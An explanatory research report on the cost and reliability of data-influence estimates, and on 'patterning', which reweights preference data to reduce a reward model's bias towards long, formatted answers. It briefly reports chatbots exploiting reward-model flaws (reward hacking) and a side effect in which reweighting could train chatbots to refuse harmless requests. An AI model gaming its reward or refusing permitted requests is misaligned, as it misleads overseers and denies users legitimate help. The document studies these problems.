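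EK-FAC requires a lot of computation before the first query. It estimates curvature matrices from data and then decomposes them, and the decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of a layer's width. It can then reuse the results for any number of queries. Sampling has no such fitting stage, but each additional example requires computing another loss at every draw.

The hundredfold advantage depends on the test's settings. Sampling took 2,000 draws with batches of 32, which is equivalent to about 1 million loss evaluations. Kreer and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on a million examples. If the fit took two gradients per example, one for the matrices and one for the corrected curvatures, it took the equivalent of 6 million loss evaluations.

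For sequences of equal length, that explains only a factor of six. Much of the rest probably came from decomposing the matrices and from a memory-saving mode that moved some work to the CPU. Without this mode, EK-FAC ran out of GPU memory. A smaller fitting set or GPUs with more memory would narrow the gap.

The advantage could also reverse with more training sequences. Scoring 74,508 sequences instead of 400 would raise the computation for sampling to the equivalent of about 150 million loss evaluations. It would add the equivalent of about 4 million to EK-FAC's computation, even if EK-FAC recomputed every training gradient for each of the 18 queries. EK-FAC would then need much less computation than sampling unless its other overheads were very large.

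Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC when many queries can share one fit, and sampling when there are few queries or the user wants token-level scores. A single forward pass gives the loss on every token in a sequence, so sampling can produce a full token-by-token matrix without extra passes. Computing this matrix with a simple version of EK-FAC would require memory proportional to the sequence length.

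The methods also differ in what they store. Sampling stores one number per example per draw, which for the reward model's training pairs comes to about 30 million numbers, or 120 megabytes at four bytes each. If there are more draws than examples, a running covariance matrix takes less space. For Pythia-2.8B, EK-FAC's stored results took 41 GiB on disk.

### How accuracy affects the cost

SGLD's small batches reduce the computation per step, but the noise they add requires smaller steps. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, work out when SGLD takes less total computation than Langevin sampling that computes the gradient on all n examples at every step. Both methods estimate the posterior average of one observable to within a root-mean-square error of e.

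With full gradients, the number of steps per unit of simulated time grows as 1/e. Each step uses all n examples, so computation grows as n/e. With small batches of size m, batch noise is the larger source of error, and the number of steps grows as 1/(me²). Each step uses m examples, so computation grows as 1/e² regardless of m. Both totals also include a factor of log(1/e), and both methods need more chains once 1/e² exceeds n.

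The next table works this out for a million examples, leaving out the logarithm and constant factors.

| Permitted error e | SGLD | Full gradients | Advantage of SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.001 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 times |
| 0.000001 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | none |

Reducing the error e from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as much computation with SGLD, but only 10 times as much with full-gradient sampling. The two methods need about the same computation when the dataset has about 1/e examples. Batches of more than about 1/e examples waste computation, because the step-size bias then limits the accuracy and SGLD's computation grows in proportion to the batch size m.

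Majka and colleagues tested these predictions only on a Gaussian model. When the observable was the sine of the parameter, reaching an error of 0.001 with batches of 20 and 100 examples took about four times as much computation with SGLD as with full gradients. With 100,000 examples, full gradients took about 130 times as much computation as SGLD.

The theorems do not cover neural networks. They rely on the limit on gradient growth, which fails even for deep linear networks. They also require each example's loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, but a network's loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others.

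The localizing term could supply the missing curvature near w* if γ/nβ is larger than the magnitude of the loss's most negative curvature there. The reward model's ratio of 167 may be large enough, but the theorems apply only if the condition holds at every weight setting.

The theorems also cover only the computation used to update the weights. This is most of the computation in an LLC estimate, but only about 2% of it in the reward model run. For influence scores and susceptibilities, greater accuracy takes a lot of computation mainly because each extra draw requires scoring all the examples again.

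### Scaling up and cutting costs

If computing time is proportional to the equivalent number of losses, the reward model's 2,000 GPU-hours would grow as follows:

| Change to the run | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Repeat with fresh chains to check the ranking | 4,000 |
| Use the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 model | 6,000 |
| Halve the sampling error, with four times as many draws | 8,000 |
| Score ten times as many training pairs | 19,000 |
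| Repeat at ten checkpoints | 20,000 |

These factors multiply, so covering ten checkpoints with half the sampling error would take about 80,000 GPU-hours. Running the chains in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Tuning adds to the computation, and Kreer and colleagues warn that it can dominate the total time. For their image classifier, they tried 20 combinations of nβ and γ. Trying 20 combinations on the reward model, with four full-length chains for each and no scoring of examples, would add about a third to the run's computation. Shorter chains would take less but might not show whether the loss settles.

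Scoring fewer examples saves the most computation. With a random tenth of the training pairs, the run would take about 320 GPU-hours. This works well for comparing groups of data, because a group's susceptibility is the average over its members, which a sample can estimate. The remaining pairs would have no scores, which is a problem for reweighting pairs individually.

Sampling only the attention weights reduces the work and memory for each step, but the saving is limited because every loss still needs a forward pass through the whole network. Sampling only the last few layers would help more, because the earlier layers' outputs would be the same at every draw and could be stored. Either restriction also changes the quantity being estimated.

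Another option is to run the sampler on a smaller model. For the same pairs and draws, Gemma 2 2B would take roughly a quarter as much computation as the 9-billion-weight model. Wang and colleagues reused the data weights from their 9-billion-weight model on models with 2 billion and 27 billion weights, without sampling again. This avoided a run of about 6,000 GPU-hours for the larger model, but it is useful only if the data weights also work on that model.

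Spacing the draws further apart would also make them more informative. For a weight with small gradients, the reward model's settings give an effective step size of about 10⁻⁶. Draws 30 steps apart along a flat direction then have a correlation of 0.47, so the 400 draws estimate a covariance about as well as 260 independent ones would. Spacing them 100 steps apart would raise that number to about 395 and add 4% to the computation.

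The alternative that takes the least computation is to skip the sampler and use dot products of gradients. This needs one gradient per training pair, plus those for the benchmark, which is less than 1% of the computation in the full run, or about 15 GPU-hours at the same speed. With γ as large as it was in the reward model run, the dot products may be close to what a perfect sampler would give. Running both methods on a few thousand pairs would show whether the sampling is worth the extra computation.

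## Are the estimates good enough to steer the training of a large model?

Developers already steer models by filtering, mixing and collecting data, but they usually have to train a model to find out what a change in the data does. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that aligning AI requires understanding how data shapes a model's internal structure. Two models that perform equally well on their training data can still behave differently elsewhere. *Patterning* aims to use estimated susceptibilities to work out the right data in advance.

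In its largest test so far, this method made a 9-billion-parameter reward model much less biased towards long answers. The estimates gave a useful direction for the change but predicted its size poorly. The study did not test whether a score that needs less compute would have worked as well.

### From susceptibilities to example weights

Starting from a trained model, the researcher chooses a few observables, such as the losses on several test sets, and estimates each one's susceptibility to every training example. These estimates form a matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per example. If s is a list of changes to the examples' weights, the predicted change in the observables' posterior averages is βχs.

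The researcher then chooses a target t, which lists the desired change in each observable. With three observables and thousands of examples, many different lists s give the same predicted change. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, and each example gets the weight

weight of example j = 1 + α(χ⁺t)_j

where α sets the overall strength. Finally, the researcher trains a new model on the reweighted data.

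When the rows of χ are linearly independent, χ⁺ equals χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹, so computing it for three observables requires inverting only a 3 × 3 matrix. Applying that inverse to the target gives the weights for a mixture of the three observables, and an example's score is its susceptibility for that mixture. Errors can therefore enter through the mixture, which all the examples share, or through the individual covariances.

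### Two tests in small transformers

The first test in *Patterning* used the 3-million-weight language model in which one direction of the susceptibility matrix had picked out the heads that continue repeated sequences. Wang and Murfet weighted each training token according to its position along that direction. They gave tokens at the end associated with repeated sequences a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

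With a weight of 0, almost no heads of this kind formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. All the reweighted models had higher loss on the original data than the unweighted ones. The changes in head formation confirm the predicted direction, but someone who knew what these heads do could have searched the text for repeated sequences directly. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

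The second test is harder to reproduce by common sense. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that just counts would accept them.

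Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in three models that had learned to nest and three that had learned to count. The observable was the excess loss, so the susceptibilities predict changes in the LLC estimate. According to singular learning theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Raising the LLC of one rule should therefore make the other more common.

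They did not apply the pseudo-inverse weights directly. They looked at the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two kinds of model, described them in words, and generated thousands more. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and are badly nested for much of their length. The researchers then trained 100 models on each dataset:

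| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both datasets shifted retraining in the intended direction, though part of the prediction had the wrong sign. The "almost nested" strings raised the estimated LLC of the nesting models and left that of the counting models nearly unchanged, as predicted. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of the counting models, but the estimates fell for both kinds. They fell more for the nesting models, so the relative change still favoured nesting. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear prediction, since the "almost equal" dataset replaced about two thirds of the original incorrect strings. A third dataset, with the same number of replacements chosen at random,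 would have shown how much of the effect came from using the susceptibilities.

### A reward model that prefers long answers

Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and chatbots trained against them learn to exploit this. RM-Bench measures the bias using 1,327 prompts, with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer has it in the Hard ones, and the styles match in the Normal ones. A reward model that judged only content would do about equally well on all three.

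Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. Their observables were the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups of comparisons, and their target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher Easy loss and lower losses on the other two. They call the study the first use of patterning beyond small models and synthetic tasks.

The resulting weights had a mean of 0.966 and a standard deviation of 0.563, and 5.3% were negative. For each pair with a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They describe this as a heuristic, and it is not equivalent to using the negative weight. If the model scores the originally preferred answer higher by f, swapping multiplies the intended gradient by e^f, which is about 7 for f = 2.

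The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The gentler target was (4, −1, −2), with α reduced from 250 to 100.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three losses, gentler | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
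| Fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, with a standard error of 1.2, and fell by 14.0 points on Easy. The gap between them shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0. The model became less biased towards style but no better at judging content. If its score is a judgement of content plus a bonus for style, reducing the bonus should raise accuracy on Hard, lower it on Easy and leave it unchanged on Normal, which roughly matches these results.

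The effect varied by subject. For chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which closed the gap between them. For code, neither accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points, and a gap of 44 points remained.

### Tracing a side effect

RM-Bench includes 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. A chatbot trained against this reward model might learn to refuse harmless requests.

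Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs with the same structure, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. Their average weight was 0.270, and 27.3% had their labels swapped. Pairs with a similar length difference but no refusal had an average weight of 0.560, so length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on these prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. Overall Hard accuracy still rose by 14.6 points.

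Weights on individual examples make this kind of diagnosis possible. The problem arose partly because the observables were too coarse: the 157 prompts made up only 12% of each loss, so a reweighting could worsen results on them while improving the total. The researchers then tried fifteen observables, one for each combination of five prompt categories and three difficulty levels. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts then fell by only 1.7 points, but the drop in the RewardBench 2 score grew from 1.4 points to 4.3, and the share of swapped labels rose to 18.1%.

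### Right direction, wrong sizes

The fifteen-loss target also provides a rough test of the predicted sizes, because the researchers requested different changes for different categories. In each one, they asked for equal and opposite changes in the Easy and Hard losses:

| Category | Relative size requested | Change in Easy accuracy | Change in Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
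| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Alarming but harmless requests | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

The researchers requested twice as large a change for code as for mathematics, but Hard accuracy rose only about a tenth as much for code. Hard accuracy on harmful requests had little room to improve because it was already 96.9%. The requested sizes did not predict the results, although this is not an exact test because loss and accuracy can change by different amounts. The main three-loss target also included a lower Normal loss, yet Normal accuracy fell slightly.

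Such mismatches are unsurprising at this strength. With nβ = 300 and 74,508 pairs, β is about 0.004, so with α = 250, αβ is about 1. The linear formula therefore predicts that the main target will raise the Easy loss by 2 nats and lower the Hard loss by 2 nats. Because a loss cannot be negative, the Hard loss could fall that far only if it started above 2 nats, but guessing between two answers gives a loss of only 0.69.

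Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked far outside the range where the linear prediction is assured. They say that the theory supplies only a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength was found empirically. They also say that the relationship between their SGLD samples and the intended posterior is "not under good theoretical control", because of step-size bias, convergence theorems that probably don't apply, and an unknown bias at finite n.

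An inaccurate estimate of the best direction for reweighting the training examples can still be useful. Suppose each example's score contains an independent error as large as the typical true score. With many examples, the estimated direction has a correlation of about 0.71 with the ideal one, and a small reweighting along it gives about 71% of the first-order effect of an ideal reweighting of the same size. Many individual weights are badly wrong, but their errors mostly cancel in the total. Errors shared by a group of similar examples do not cancel.

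### A check on the published susceptibilities

Because susceptibilities keep the total weight fixed, their exact values must average to zero over the training set, but the published estimates do not. For the Hard loss on chat prompts, the average over all 74,508 pairs is −0.027. Wang and colleagues attribute this to subtracting losses from small batches instead of the loss on the whole dataset. Anyone with the scores can correct it by subtracting each observable's overall average.

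The correction matters for interpreting the results. The training set includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, and 22,624 from Magpie Ultra, which has no such purpose. More weight on OffsetBias should raise the Easy losses and lower the Hard ones. The table shows the correction for two of the fifteen observables:

| Average susceptibility | OffsetBias, published | OffsetBias, corrected | Magpie Ultra, published | Magpie Ultra, corrected |
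|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Hard | −0.074 | −0.047 | −0.005 | +0.022 |
| Code, Easy | −0.003 | +0.005 | −0.010 | −0.002 |

OffsetBias has the expected sign for nine of the ten Easy and Hard losses in the published averages, and for all ten after the correction. Wang and colleagues conclude from the mostly negative published averages for Magpie Ultra that these pairs generally help the model. In the corrected averages, however, extra weight on these pairs lowers the Easy loss in all five categories but raises the Hard loss in all five. This helps explain why patterning reduced their weights.

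This is good evidence that the estimates can identify the effect of a large group of examples. It is much weaker evidence about individual pairs, because averaging over thousands of pairs removes most of the independent error.

### Would a simpler method have worked?

Of the surface features, length correlates most strongly with the three-loss weights, at −0.228 between a pair's weight and how many more words its preferred answer has than the rejected one. To test whether length alone would be enough, Wang and colleagues built weights from the difference in word count and retrained once. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. In a comparable single run, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered Easy by 13.6 and RewardBench 2 by 1.5.

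The length weights were much too strong for a fair comparison. A pair whose length difference was one standard deviation above average got a weight of −1.5. For the same difference, patterning reduces the weight by 0.13 on average, and the control's reduction in weight is 19 times as large. If the control's effects scaled linearly, a control weakened to match patterning's gain on Hard would lower scores by about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2. That would still be worse than patterning, but by a smaller margin. The researchers note that they did not tune the control and that another strength might give a better trade-off.

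They report no comparison with weights from fresh chains, which would show whether the sampler gives the same weights twice, or with randomly shuffled weights, which would show what a similar amount of reweighting and label swapping does by itself. They also report no comparison with EK-FAC scores, which, like plain dot products of gradients, would show whether sampling adds anything. The five training runs behind each result all used the same weights, so the standard error of 1.2 points reflects the randomness of retraining but not the randomness of the sampler.

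The weights do contain real information, because they also worked on other models. Without any new sampling, the three-loss weights gave these changes:

| Retrained model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

Noise would not produce gains like those on the two Gemma models. Text length should affect any reward model trained on this data, so the weak result on Llama (standard error 1.6 points on Hard) suggests that the weights reflect more than length. That result also limits how far developers can reuse one set of weights across models.

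*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the same bias without retraining. It used a sparse autoencoder to find ten internal features that respond to formatting, and switched them off while the reward model scored answers. Across six models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. The best result was +10.3 on Hard, −5.5 on Easy and +1.6 overall, almost the same as the fifteen-loss target's +10.2, −5.6 and +1.7, though the models differ, so the comparison is rough. Wang and colleagues also quote a gain of 13.2 points from a version that chose its features using RM-Bench answers. That version is closer to their own method, which uses RM-Bench losses.

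Results from Sun and colleagues also show why Hard accuracy alone is a poor measure of success. In one model, subtracting the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%. But Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, so the intervention largely reversed the bias.

Better data can improve all three scores at once. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports reward models trained on 26 million selected pairs, about 350 times as many as in the patterning study. The Llama 3.1 8B model scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Human annotators and language models checked the labels, and the researchers searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. Like patterning, this search targets a model's weaknesses, but it doesn't require a posterior. Patterning is more attractive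 when new data are scarce or expensive, and developers could also apply it to a curated dataset.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The pseudo-inverse can turn a small error in the susceptibility matrix into a large one. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, warn that an error of size δ in a singular value σ becomes an error of about δ/σ² in the pseudo-inverse. The error is therefore amplified most in the directions where the data have little effect on the observables.

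Suppose there are two groups of training data, A and B, and two observables, the Easy and Hard losses. A unit of extra weight on A raises the Easy loss by 1 and the Hard loss by 0.9, while a unit on B raises the Easy loss by 0.9 and the Hard loss by 1. The matrix of these effects has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so its singular values are 1.9 and 0.1. To raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1, we need to add 10 units of weight to A and remove 10 from B, because 10 − 9 = 1 and 9 − 10 = −1.

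Now suppose sampling error changes both off-diagonal entries. The last column uses the damped (ridge) inverse described earlier, with ρ = 0.01.

| Estimated off-diagonal entries | Plain inverse: change to A, B | Ridge inverse: change to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | +10, −10 | +5, −5 |
| 0.95 | +20, −20 | +4, −4 |
| 0.99 | +100, −100 | +1, −1 |
| 1.05 | −20, +20 | −4, +4 |

An error of 0.05 doubles the answer from the plain inverse, and an error of 0.15 reverses its sign. The ridge inverse keeps the answer within reasonable bounds, but it halves the correct answer and cannot correct a wrong sign.

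Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse and did not test whether the ridge version would change their results. The plain version may have worked for three losses because, according to the corrected averages, the OffsetBias pairs move the Easy and Hard losses in opposite directions. The difference between those two losses may therefore be a well-measured direction, unlike in the example. With fifteen observables, more directions could be poorly measured. The wider spread of weights and the larger share of label swaps are consistent with amplified error, although α was also higher. Publishing the singular values, with error bars from separate chains, would help settle this.

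### From the posterior to an ordinary optimizer

Susceptibilities predict how averages over a posterior change. Retraining, however, uses an optimizer, which ends at one weight setting and need not follow the posterior. *Patterning* calls the link between the posterior and the retrained model a hypothesis, and cites Mingard and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021) as partial support.

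Suppose the loss is quadratic and reweighting the data moves its minimum a distance b along a direction with curvature μ. An optimizer that starts from the old weights and runs until it converges moves the full distance b. The average of the localized posterior moves b · nβμ/(nβμ + γ), because the localizing term, with strength γ, pulls it towards the old weights. The two movements are therefore close only when nβμ is much larger than γ. At the reward model's settings, γ/(nβ) is 167, so in a direction with a curvature of 1 the posterior average moves only 0.6% as far as the optimizer.

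Short training runs are more similar to a strongly localized posterior. After T steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the weights have moved by b(1 − e^(−ημT)), which is about bημT in a weakly curved direction. The posterior average moves by about bμ · nβ/γ when the spring is strong. Both movements are proportional to the curvature, so the predicted direction of movement can be right even when the predicted size is wrong. This may help explain why the reward model results were useful, since the researchers trained for only one pass through the data.

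The argument is weaker for the actual experiment, which restarted training from Gemma 2 9B instead of continuing from the biased reward model where the susceptibilities were measured. The new run could have reached a solution where the data have different effects. Its success shows that the local measurements were still informative for this bias. It doesn't show that they would be informative about a skill or motive that depends on early training, when the sign of an example's influence can differ from its sign at the end.

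### What frontier training would require

The estimates must first be repeatable, which can be partly tested without new sampling. Wang and colleagues ran four chains, so they could compute one set of weights from two chains and another from the other two. If the two sets had a correlation of 0.5 and their errors were independent, weights from all four chains would correlate at about 0.82 with noise-free weights. A correlation much lower than 0.5 between the two sets would be a reason to run longer chains before retraining. Detecting errors shared by all the chains would still require a different sampler or different settings.

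Developers would also need predictions on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the target. Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when selecting the target and α, so it was not a held-out test. They could have treated its loss as another observable and estimated its susceptibilities from the same draws, with little extra computation. That would have predicted the side effect before any retraining. Repeating this for several weak reweightings and comparing predicted and actual losses would show where the linear range ends. Developers could also estimate susceptibilities again on reweighted data, since *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* already estimates them at distributions other than the training one.

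How much error is tolerable depends on its consequences. A developer might accept a small loss of accuracy on code, but not a 44-point fall on harmless requests. RM-Bench happened to contain prompts that revealed this failure, but a developer may have no benchmark for the behaviour that a reweighting damages. Adding observables protects more behaviours, but each one adds a row to the matrix and can make the inversion less stable. Setting negative weights to zero would be a sensible precaution for safety data, where a swapped label trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

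The compute required is manageable for a preference dataset of this size, but not for a whole pretraining corpus. *Patterning* suggests training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only during short critical periods of training. There is more evidence for reusing weights from a smaller model, but so far the larger model was only three times the size of the smaller one and came from the same family, and both trained on the same preference pairs.

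Style bias is also unusually easy to target, because researchers can change an answer's style without changing its content. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) to be harder to separate from genuine quality. Their study doesn't go beyond the reward model. The next test is to train chatbots against the original and reweighted versions and see whether those trained against the reweighted version give shorter answers without becoming less accurate or refusing more harmless requests.
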